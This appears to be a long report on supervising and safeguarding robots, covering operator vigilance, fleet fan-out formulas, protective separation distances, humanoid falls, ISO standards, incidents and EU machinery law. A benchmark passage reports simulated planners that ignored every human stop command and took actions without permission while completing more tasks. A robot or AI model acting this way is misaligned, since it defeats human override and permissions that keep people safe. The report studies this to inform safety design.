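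Taking over from an automated system takes skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored the plant for a year may be a beginner again. She also takes over when something unusual is happening, so the job needs more skill than normal, and she needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for the process.

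Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer makes decisions faster than the operator can, using more information, she can't check them as they're made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

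Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

This argument applies to some people who supervise robots more than others. An owner won't forget how to fold a towel just because a robot has been doing it, so she can always finish the job herself. Remote operators and factory technicians are much closer to Bainbridge's operators, because steering an arm through cameras is a skill that needs practice. Robots that learn their movements are also harder to check than a chemical plant in one respect, because a display can show the correct temperature for a tank, but there is no single correct path for a hand reaching around a jug.

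However, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, and many chores, such as folding a towel, can be stopped halfway with little or no harm.

### Measured lapses, misplaced trust and slow takeovers

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention. Twelve people, most of them with some piloting experience, trained for at least an hour and a half. Each then supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened.

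Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator knew about a problem but was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when she hadn't noticed it, although these times varied widely. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the large gap between the two averages suggests that a better way of noticing that a drone was in trouble would have helped more than a faster way of giving commands.

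The experiment also shows that automated advice can distract people from the machines they supervise. One version of the software predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones, even though following a recommendation sometimes removed one conflict and created another. In the busier sessions, their drones queued significantly longer than those of people whose software acted by itself unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

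Too little trust also causes problems. Bainbridge reports a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. In another study, people left most of the responsibility to the computer when their workload was light, and overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy. If that pattern is general, people check a machine less when they have more time to do it.

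Estimates of takeover time depend on how much the person has to find out first. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, puts a manual takeover at about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. Bainbridge's control-room operators took at least 15 minutes to get a feel for their situation. Taking over a robot holding a cup is probably closer to the drone case, because a person can understand most of the scene at a glance. Taking over a robot halfway through cooking dinner may be closer to the control-room case, because a picture of the pan doesn't show whether the chicken has been in it for two minutes or twenty.

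Experience affects when people intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to move to. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, usually at an obvious sign of trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall. The more experienced groups waited until the robot was closer to failing, to give it a chance to recover.

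Stepping in too early does little harm when a person supervises one robot at home, but with a fleet, each unnecessary intervention takes time from a robot that needs help. The participants in the experiment were probably more alert than supervisors would be at work, because they knew they were there to spot trouble and each recording contained some. Staying alert is much harder on a night shift when nothing goes wrong for hours.

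Human intervention doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote operation corrected simulated robots during training on three tasks. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. This measure may undervalue some corrections, since backing the arm away before trying again can look worse for a moment and still rescue the task. But handovers do seem clumsy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training method that excludes the moments around a switch from robot to human control, to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements.

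Takeover times measured in cars probably underestimate those in homes, because a driver in a partly automated car already faces the road and has a wheel in front of her, while a robot's owner may be in another room without her phone at hand. But a robot can often stop safely where it is, unlike a car on a motorway, so many robot faults don't need a quick takeover.

### How many robots can one person handle?

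Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from the time a robot can run alone before its performance drops too far and the time a person needs to put it right:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{help}}} + 1.$$

One person can supervise six robots if each runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While the first robot runs alone, the supervisor has time to help the other five for 2 minutes each, and she gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

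This timetable works only if the robots need help one at a time and she never rests. If they need help at random moments, several will sometimes need it at once. The table shows what happens with the same averages under the standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines.

| Robots | Share of time she is busy | Chance that a robot must wait for help | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
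| 2 | 32% | 17% | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 1 min 18 s |
| 5 | 72% | 60% | 2 min |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 2 min 51 s |

With six robots, the operator is already busy nearly three out of four times that a robot calls, and the robots that have to wait do so for about four minutes on average. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, she should supervise four robots.

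Even that estimate assumes she notices every call immediately. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time a robot waits for help to the time she spends helping it. If a robot waits three minutes on average before she starts, the estimate falls from six robots to $10/(2+3)+1 = 3$. In their drone experiment, counting the waits lowered the predicted number by 36 to 67 per cent. The number fell least for the software that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it, so a high level of automation reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

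The corrected formula can also underestimate how many robots one person can supervise. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people use two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. With eight, each robot spent about half its time waiting. People did best with four to six robots. The simple formula gave a limit between 2.45 and 4.32, depending on which sessions supplied the measurements, while the corrected formula, which includes waiting time, gave fewer than two.

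This is probably because an idle robot in a maze does little damage, so an extra one was worth having even if it often waited. But people with six or eight robots also left more of them in the maze when time ran out. The right number of robots depends on how much harm waiting does, which neither formula includes. A robot left waiting with a pan on the heat may start a fire, while one with an empty tote loses only a few minutes of work.

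The formula can also serve the opposite purpose. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a similar ratio plus one as the smallest suitable fleet, because the goal was to keep an operator constantly busy recording demonstrations. A company that sizes its fleet this way gets the most from the operator's wages but leaves her no spare time for an emergency.

### A supervisor with a fleet

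The example of 10 minutes alone and 2 minutes of help roughly fits the tote-carrying robot at Erlangen, if it fails one time in ten. A supervisor could handle six such robots according to the formula, or four under the 70 per cent limit.

Robots in a fleet may also fail at the same time, because those that run the same network could all have trouble with the same batch of dented totes or the same change in lighting. If all six stop together, the last one waits ten minutes for help, but a spare supervisor for such moments is hard to justify on an ordinary day.

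Recent training systems use larger groups of robots. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve real robots. One watched the robots from the floor, called for takeovers and put objects back in place, while the other took over remotely. Software also predicted when a robot would need help. After training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of attempts on four tasks. This is good evidence that two people can keep twelve robots learning, when failed attempts provide useful data, but a failure in production may damage the product, for example by scratching a car door.

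The person on the floor can't watch all twelve robots at once. If she looks at each for five seconds in turn, a robot that starts a mistake just after she looks away has 55 seconds to finish it. Estimating how many robots she can supervise from how much help they need therefore gives too high a number if the robots don't reliably call for help. A robot that has misplaced a part without detecting it doesn't call, so the formula counts it as running well.

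*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of one robot to estimate that ten would take up between 8.5 and 31 per cent of an operator's time, depending on the task. Even at the upper figure, one person could serve more than 30 robots if average workload were the only constraint. But the paper cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once, and nobody tested the estimate by running ten robots. If calls came at random at the 31 per cent rate, the operator would already be busy for about one in four of them.

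*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested having one person guide four robots at once through cluttered scenes. This cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots succeeded slightly less often, and the system waited about 15 seconds on average for the person. Many factories would accept that trade if a waiting robot doesn't hold up other work.

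It is less clear how supervisors should divide the work. Zhai and colleagues gave their two people separate roles to reduce task switching and training costs. But *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study with 28 people and eight real robots, suggests that some overlap may be better because it gives operators flexibility and increases their trust in each other. Overlap also lets one supervisor cover for another who is away, but an alarm may go unanswered if each assumes the other has responded.

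### An owner who is asleep, away or unable to judge

The formula is reassuring for homes, which usually have only one robot, but it applies only if the supervisor is available. If a robot gets stuck at 11 p.m. and its owner wakes at 7 a.m., it waits eight hours for help. That delay is fine if the robot is beside the laundry basket, but someone could trip over it in a dark hallway on the way to the bathroom. Alerts could wake the owner for every fault, but the owner would probably turn them off eventually.

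An owner who is away can in principle answer on her phone, but she has to see the message, open the camera, work out what has happened since she left and choose a response. If she is driving or in a meeting, she may be as unreachable as someone asleep. NEO's remote operators don't cover for her, since they connect only for booked sessions. She can approve tomorrow's chores or review today's while she is out, but she can't be relied on to stop the robot in time.

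The difficulty with a child supervising a robot is judgement. A seven-year-old can press a stop button as fast as an adult, but may not recognise that a robot carrying a kettle is dangerous, and may send the robot after the cat for fun. If a robot takes commands from any voice in the house, the child is effectively one of its supervisors.

A person with dementia may judge her own wants well in the morning and poorly by evening. She may forget that she asked for something, or say yes because the question confuses her, so her approval is weak evidence that an action is right. She may also find the robot frightening and want it to stop, and it usually should, even if she can't explain why. Stopping a robot takes far less understanding than approving what it does, so a sensible design would let anyone in the house stop it but only some people start it or change its instructions.

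That division still leaves nobody to spot trouble that the person with dementia doesn't recognise. A relative who checks the record at the weekend can notice that a robot keeps putting the medicine in the wrong drawer, but by then the mistake may be six days old. Calling this household "supervised" because a relative has the app would be misleading.

### Will better robots still need people?

Plus One Robotics sells human supervision for robots, so it benefits from the view that robots will keep needing it. But people who don't stand to benefit also make good arguments for that view. Zhai and colleagues consider human intervention an "absolute necessity" for current models, because robots often can't find the right movement in unfamiliar situations. Bainbridge argues that some tasks will stay with people because automating them costs more than it is worth, or because the public won't accept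 a dangerous system without a person in it.

The opposing case is that each improvement lengthens the time a robot can run alone. *Plan or not* (2014) found that giving robots the ability to plan raised measured fan-out from 1.66 to 2.30 in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Robots trained with machine learning could improve far more. If the tote-carrying robot's success rate rose from 90 to 99.9 per cent, it would fail about once every 1,000 minutes, and with two minutes of help per failure, the formula would give 501 robots per person.

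But the remaining failures may be harder to fix. A better model first learns to handle ordinary problems like a slipped grip, which leaves the supervisor with cases no one has seen before. If these take 20 minutes each, the figure falls from 501 to 51. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that the time a robot runs alone is an imperfect measure of progress, because simply slowing the robot down can increase it.

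Robots with better models will probably each need much less supervision, but the people who still supervise them will need more skill. Supervising a large fleet gives them practice, since one person with 51 of these robots gets a difficult case about every 20 minutes. An owner whose single robot fails twice a year gets almost no practice.

### Stopping a robot and disputing its decision

An emergency stop ends a robot's movement but doesn't signal to the robot or its managers that the decision was wrong, and the robot may do the same thing again after the restart. To challenge a decision, a worker needs a way to find out why the robot made it, propose another and make the change last.

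A robot responds to human intervention only if its designers provided for it. Qin and colleagues tested four planners in simulated homes, with 25 scenarios in which a human supervisor told the system to stop, changed the limits of its task or ended a chain of actions. Two planners detected none of these interventions because they had no mechanism for human override. A third detected 56 per cent. The fourth, to which the researchers had added checks for human commands, detected and obeyed all of them. All four planners were simplified versions made for the test.

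The two planners that ignored every intervention completed 100 per cent of their tasks, while the one that obeyed completed 52 per cent. A buyer who compared robots only by completed tasks would therefore have picked one that keeps going when told to stop.

Understanding the decision is harder. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's reasoning, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if these are less efficient. Otherwise someone who disagrees can't tell where the disagreement begins. A robot that learned its behavior may have no readable chain of reasons, and the plan it displays may have little influence on how its arm moves, as in the system that *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* examined.

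A worker doesn't always need to know why a robot made a decision, though. If she knows a part is cracked, a useful system would let her mark it, send the robot on to the next part and keep a record for whoever maintains the robot. Training on her correction could change how the whole fleet behaves. Corrections are often no better than what the robot was about to do, so someone would have to check them first, preferably someone who has done the job.

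Workers may find it hardest to dispute decisions that no single robot makes. If a fleet of robots delivers parts faster than a worker can comfortably fit them, she can stop one robot, but the production target stays the same and she may be blamed for the delay. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Those operators could overrule the machine, but apparently did so only when no manager was there to object.

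## What keeps people safe when nobody is watching the robot?

Engineers can protect people from collisions fairly well when nobody is supervising the robot, by fencing it in or making it stop when someone comes near. Falls are harder to guard against, because a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and may fall on someone if an emergency stop cuts that power. Bad decisions are even harder, since a robot that moves slowly and touches nobody can still put a sealed jar on a hot stove, where it could burst.

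### Fences and force limits

A safety fence keeps people out of a robot's reach, and its gate usually has a switch that cuts the robot's power when someone opens it. The switch protects people as long as they enter through the gate. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker who climbed over such a fence to repair a robot arm and accidentally set it moving. His colleagues couldn't help him because they didn't know that opening the fence would stop the robot. In 1984, an American operator got past a safety rail to clear scrap metal, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, and apparently thought that end was safe.

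A fence works just as well around a robot with learned skills, because it doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its movements. The fence's weakness is that people sometimes have a good reason to go inside it.

If a robot has to share a space with people, its designers can limit how hard it hits them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes this method, called power and force limiting, in which the permitted speed depends on the part of the body. Suppose that a body part of mass $m_h$ can take a force $F_{max}$ and gives way like a spring of stiffness $k$, and that the robot's moving parts have mass $m_r$. Setting the energy of the impact equal to the energy the spring can absorb gives the highest permitted speed:

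$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

As an example with invented numbers, the body part might weigh 4 kilograms, have a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and tolerate a force of 100 newtons. A 20-kilogram arm could then hit it at up to 0.24 metres per second. Halving the arm's mass raises the limit only to 0.26 metres per second, because the light body part gets pushed away in either case. Padding that cuts the stiffness to a quarter doubles the permitted speed, so soft covers may improve safety more than a lighter arm.

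A force limit offers much less protection when the robot is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

### How far away must the robot stop?

The other common method stops the robot before it touches anyone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) examines robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when she reaches the protective field. For example, if the fields begin three metres and one metre from the robot, it moves at half speed when she is two metres away.

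The size of the protective field has to allow for everything that happens before the robot comes to rest. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, now contains the formula as a requirement. It previously stood in a separate technical specification. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out its terms:

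$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$ during the system's reaction time $T_r$ and the robot's stopping time $T_s$. The robot keeps moving towards her at speed $v_r$ while the system reacts, then travels another $S_s$ while braking. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before being detected, and the two $Z$ terms allow for errors in measuring the person's and the robot's positions.

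The first column below uses that paper's example, a small fixed arm. The second keeps the arm but has the person approach at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed in a related standard on sensor placement. The last two use stopping times from *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which found that a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. All four columns assume steady braking and the same margins.

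| | Arm, slow approach | Arm, walking approach | Humanoid, quick stop | Humanoid, slow stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's speed | 0.8 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Robot's speed | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.08 s | 0.08 s | 0.12 s | 0.12 s |
| Stopping time | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Distance the person covers | 0.18 m | 0.37 m | 0.67 m | 1.79 m |
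| Distance the robot covers | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.14 m | 0.31 m |
| Margins | 0.12 m | 0.12 m | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| Required separation | 0.35 m | 0.53 m | 0.93 m | 2.22 m |

Engineers have to plan for the slow stop because they can't know when someone will walk in. A humanoid that must stay 2.2 metres from people would stand still whenever anyone entered a small kitchen, and it could never hand anyone a cup. To do that, it would have to limit the force it uses at close range instead of keeping its distance.

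Most of the distance the robot needs comes from the person's walking, so slowing the robot shortens it only a little. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would need 2.5 metres instead of 2.2. Lower speed does make a collision much milder, since halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend at most 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). They also call for a success rate of at least 90 per cent in gripping rigid objects, which is low for a robot that carries a kettle because it allows one grip in ten to fail.

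The usual calculation assumes that the person approaches at a constant speed, but a running child could easily exceed 1.6 metres per second. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for steady acceleration instead and uses the margin $C$ to cover jerkier movements.

All of this also depends on a sensor that reliably detects people. Ding and colleagues used a light curtain with known failure rates, which is a row of beams across the open side of the workspace. Their robot also had an onboard laser sensor that could stop it near an obstacle, but they left this out of their safety case because nobody had established how often it fails. Homes have no light curtains, so a household robot would have to rely on the kind of onboard sensor they left out.

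For fixed arms, sensors on the robot seem closer to replacing fences. Mantis Robotics (2026) says that an independent testing company has certified its MR-1 arm to work without a fence at speeds of up to 10 metres per second. This is the company's own announcement, and the arm has a fixed base, so it can't lose its balance when it stops.

### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

An ordinary emergency stop cuts the power to the motors. A fixed arm then brakes and stays where it is, and a wheeled cart rolls to a halt. The method is very reliable because it needs little to work. In a Siemens reference system that Ding and colleagues describe, two monitored switches cut the power. The calculated rate of dangerous failures is 1.45 per billion hours.

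A walking robot falls over when it loses power. Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint, and a safety engineer told the paper that one "can fall over and crush you". If such a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 800 joules. That is about 70 times its energy when moving at 0.5 metres per second, so a speed limit near people barely reduces this danger.

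Ding and colleagues at Siemens set up the emergency stop on their G1 robot to make it stand still with its power on, so that it wouldn't immediately fall. But the robot then depends on its balancing software to stay safe, and a fault in that software may be the reason someone pressed the button. The robot also has to put its foot down before it can stop, and stopping too sharply can tip it over.

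Ding and colleagues cut off the robot's radio link in four different ways, three times each. Every time, the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28 per cent chance of passing all twelve trials. Nobody has established how often the balancing software fails, and the robot's computer isn't built to the standard that safety equipment requires. The researchers could evaluate the light curtain and the controller outside the robot with established methods, but they don't claim that the complete system is certifiable.

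Their time budget puts the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, including an ordinary radio delay of 39 milliseconds. If the link fails and the robot waits the full limit of 192 milliseconds before reacting, the total is closer to 1.27 seconds. In that extra time, a person walking towards the robot covers another quarter of a metre.

An emergency stop can also cause a collision. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated emergency stops at many moments while a G1 humanoid picked up an object, carried it and set it down. In about 30 per cent of the sampled moments, the stop ended badly, usually because the robot's upper body hit something as it returned to a standing pose with its feet in place. The stopping software had no information about the furniture around the robot, so a version with that information might do much better.

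Sun and colleagues trained a network to recognise these moments, so that the robot could stop before it got into such a position. In a test on five runs of a real G1, the network caught 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments but also flagged 30 per cent of the safe ones. In every 100 moments, if 35 were unsafe, roughly the share in its training data, the network would miss about two of those and raise about 20 false alarms, which might soon lead a factory to turn it off.

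The researchers argue that a stricter setting, which catches over 99 per cent of unsafe moments, meets SIL 2, an industrial reliability level for safety systems. This claim seems too strong because the figure comes from simulation, and at that setting the network recognised only 62 per cent of the safe moments. In another simulated test, the share of unsafe moments the network caught fell from 89 to 75 per cent when the floor had more grip. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, are more cautious and write that a monitor trained on data can't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

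### Falling safely, and separate safety computers

If a robot can't avoid falling, it can still fall in a less dangerous way. Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid 4NE1 tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, and otherwise collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A robot that sinks straight down endangers a much smaller area than one that topples over, but it would still land on a toddler or a cat at its feet. The company gave no test results.

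Agility's newest Digit robot stops, or sits down if necessary, when people are near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting is a sensible precaution because it brings the robot's weight closer to the ground before anything goes wrong, though it requires working motors. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar wheeled machines. Dexmate, an American company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep its robots upright. This looks like the simplest solution where the floor is flat.

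Several companies also want a safety system to run alongside the robot's learned model. Nvidia has announced one that checks sensor data for hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it carry on when they are safe. If the safety system has its own computer, it can stop the robot even if the main computer crashes or picks a bad movement. Nvidia's Amit Goel told Mint that the two systems need to exchange information often, which should prevent needless stops. But the more the safety system relies on information from the main one, the more easily a single mistake can affect both. The safety system also needs a safe way to stop the robot, so it can't solve the problem of falls on its own.

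### The ISO standard for robots that must balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for industrial robots that become unstable without power. According to its original proposal, the existing standards are not enough because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover factories.

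According to ISO, the new standard, ISO 25785-1, is a committee draft under review. It covers two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. A planned second part will cover installing such robots in a workplace. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, gave May 2028 as the target for publication. Mint also reports mid-2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard.

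Companies will therefore be using humanoids for more than a year and a half before the standard exists, and even then it won't cover homes. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. It also excludes robots whose travel a person fully controls and loads that are dangerous to handle, such as molten metal or acid. The revised ISO 10218-1 doesn't help households either, because its scope excludes consumer products and places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

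Another new international standard, described in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), sets out tests of how well legged service robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. It could help a buyer pick a steadier robot, but it measures performance and doesn't specify what should happen when the robot falls.

### Safe movements, dangerous decisions

Suppose a robot picks up a sealed jar of soup, carries it slowly across an empty kitchen and sets it gently on a hot stove. A few minutes later the soup boils, the pressure rises and the jar bursts, perhaps as someone walks in. The safeguards described so far would not have stopped the robot, because they measure distance, speed, force and balance, and all of these were within safe limits.

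A list of forbidden actions would have trouble preventing this. Putting a jar on a counter is harmless, and so is putting an open pan on the stove. The danger comes from combining heat with a closed lid, and a kitchen has too many such combinations for anyone to list. A robot that chooses its own chores will encounter more of them than one that follows instructions, because nobody has thought the job through beforehand.

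A household can limit the robot's choices by forbidding it to use the stove, or by fitting a stove that only a person can switch on. This protects people even when the robot's judgement is poor, but it also rules out cooking, one of the chores people would most like to hand over. Without such limits, the robot has to recognise the danger itself.

Researchers have begun to test for this ability. Qin and colleagues list several benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench for safe task planning, EARBench for awareness of physical risks, and IS-Bench for safety while a model interacts with its surroundings. A model can do well on one part of the problem and badly on another. It might refuse an instruction to heat a sealed jar but still heat one when told only to warm up the soup. A test for robots that act on their own initiative would have to give no instruction at all.

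Outsiders who took control of a connected robot could also misuse it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that researchers had given cybersecurity less attention than physical safety.

### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

EmbodiedGovBench, which Qin and colleagues published in April 2026, tests whether a robot keeps to its permissions and remains under control when something changes. It doesn't test whether the robot can recognize danger on its own. In one example, a robot in a simulated kitchen has to bring a mug but can't see it on the counter. The mug may be in a cabinet of fragile items, which the robot may open only with a supervisor's approval. To pass, the robot has to ask first or look elsewhere, because opening the cabinet without approval fails the test even if it completes the task.

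Besides the 25 human-override scenarios covered earlier, the researchers ran 25 scenarios for each of four other problems: forbidden actions, worsening conditions such as a failing sensor, failed steps, and software updates during a task. They used the same four planners. One chose the actions that seemed most feasible, one pursued only the task, one wrote its own code, and one had added checks for permissions and human commands.

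| | Feasibility planner | Task-only planner | Code-writing planner | Planner with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions taken without permission | 5% | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| Completeness of the record in the permission test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Worsening conditions detected | 84% | 56% | 88% | 88% |
| Software updates detected | 68% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Human commands obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
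| Tasks completed, all scenarios | 90% | 90% | 88% | 70% |

The first three planners completed almost the same share of tasks, but one broke the rules far less often than the others. This was more or less an accident, because it rated unfamiliar actions as unlikely to succeed and many of those actions were forbidden.

Missing records matter most when nobody was watching. If a family comes home to a broken cabinet and the robot has no log of its permissions, they can't tell whether it ignored a rule or nobody had set one.

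The planners were also better at detecting problems than at dealing with them. The code-writing planner detected 88 per cent of the worsening conditions but adapted to only 56 per cent. The planner with checks detected every software update but successfully adjusted its plan in only 32 per cent of cases. Home robots will probably receive updates overnight, so a robot could fail to adjust the next morning while its owner is unaware that anything has changed.

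All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery from failed steps, such as a missed grip or a blocked path, even though they finished fewer than half of those tasks. Qin and colleagues think these scenarios were too easy, because a planner that blindly tries again rarely breaks a rule. Trying again could be the wrong thing to do when a real robot is handling a cracked glass.

The planner with checks had an advantage because the researchers gave it tools for the same things they measured. They also wrote the rules that decided which actions were right. About a fifth of the scenarios had no fully correct answer, for example because one rule forbade using the stove and another allowed it. In those cases the researchers rewarded the more cautious choice, though other households might decide differently. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts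 fewer accidents with real robots.

The benchmark gives some reason to put the checks outside the learned model, where they work even if the model's judgement is bad. But a check can enforce only the rules it contains. If the robot has permission to use the stove and no rule mentions closed lids, the system will record the decision in full but won't stop the robot from heating the sealed jar.

### Documented incidents

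A 35-kilogram Unitree G1 robot was dancing for an audience in China when it turned unexpectedly towards the front row. Its outstretched arm hit one child in the face and brushed another's, according to Infobae. Infobae attributes most documented incidents of this kind to faults in software or calibration but reports no established cause for this one. Mint mentions what seems to be a different case, in which a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China.

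The audience was within the robot's reach when it turned. A gap of a few metres between the robot and the front row would probably have prevented the injury, even if nobody understood the fault that made it turn.

The cause of an injury at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, is much clearer. Infobae reports that a software engineer was programming robots there in 2023 when, according to witnesses, one that moved aluminium parts pinned him and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. Another worker pressed the emergency stop. An official report found that someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line. It lists a cut on the engineer's left hand.

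The Tesla robot was a conventional industrial machine, so the accident is not evidence about humanoids or learned models. As in the deaths of the 1980s, a person was within reach of a robot that still had power. The emergency stop worked only because a colleague was there to press it. The machine was fixed in place, so it could lose power without falling on the engineer, whereas a humanoid might have fallen.

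Infobae describes several other cases, most of them known from videos. In one, a humanoid flailed its arms and legs in what looked like a workplace, supposedly on its first day, and two men had to hold it. Nobody has identified the model or said whether it malfunctioned or was undergoing a test. Such videos show that these incidents happen but not how often, because people share the dramatic cases and rarely film robots working normally.

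Makers told Mint they know of nobody killed or seriously injured by a humanoid robot. They have an interest in saying so, and they might not hear of every injury. Their statement also means little unless we know how many hours robots have worked near people. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, mostly by robots that had to stay behind barriers. Even if nobody had been seriously injured in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury in about 22,000 hours, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would cause about 90 serious injuries a year.

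## What must makers and users do by law before such a robot goes to work?

In the European Union (EU), the maker of a factory robot must assess its risks before selling it, and the employer who buys it must assess them again where it will work. From January 2027, some robots must also record their safety decisions and let a supervisor stop them remotely. In July 2026, the EU removed planned stricter duties for AI in machinery from its AI law and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to write replacements. The United States and China rely mainly on general safety laws and voluntary standards. None of these laws currently requires anyone to watch a robot while it works.

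### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a robot's maker

The European Union's main law on robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and places most duties on manufacturers, including companies that build robots only for their own factories.

The manufacturer first works out what the robot is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and reduces the risks in a fixed order. Safer design comes first, then guards and other protective devices, then warnings, so a warning can't replace a guard that the manufacturer could have fitted. If the robot's behaviour is meant to evolve after the sale, the assessment also has to cover the foreseeable hazards of those changes.

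Some further duties apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space.
- The robot must be able to record how its safety software reaches decisions, and the data must last for a year.
- People must be able to correct the robot at any time to keep it safe.
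- Where relevant, the robot must communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way its operators can understand.

The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Lee and colleagues' desk robot, which rewrites its memory of a person's routine every night, seems to qualify. A robot whose network changes only when the manufacturer sends an update is harder to classify. Its manufacturer could argue that nothing evolves by itself, while an inspector could answer that the robot got all its behaviour from machine learning. Many of the robots in current trials are probably of this kind, so the choice between these readings matters a good deal.

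The duty to stay within a defined task is only as strict as the definition. A robot whose task is "carry totes from the stack to the conveyor" may do little else. If a manufacturer defines the task as "household chores", a robot that puts a sealed jar on a hot stove is arguably still within it.

### Outside checks and records

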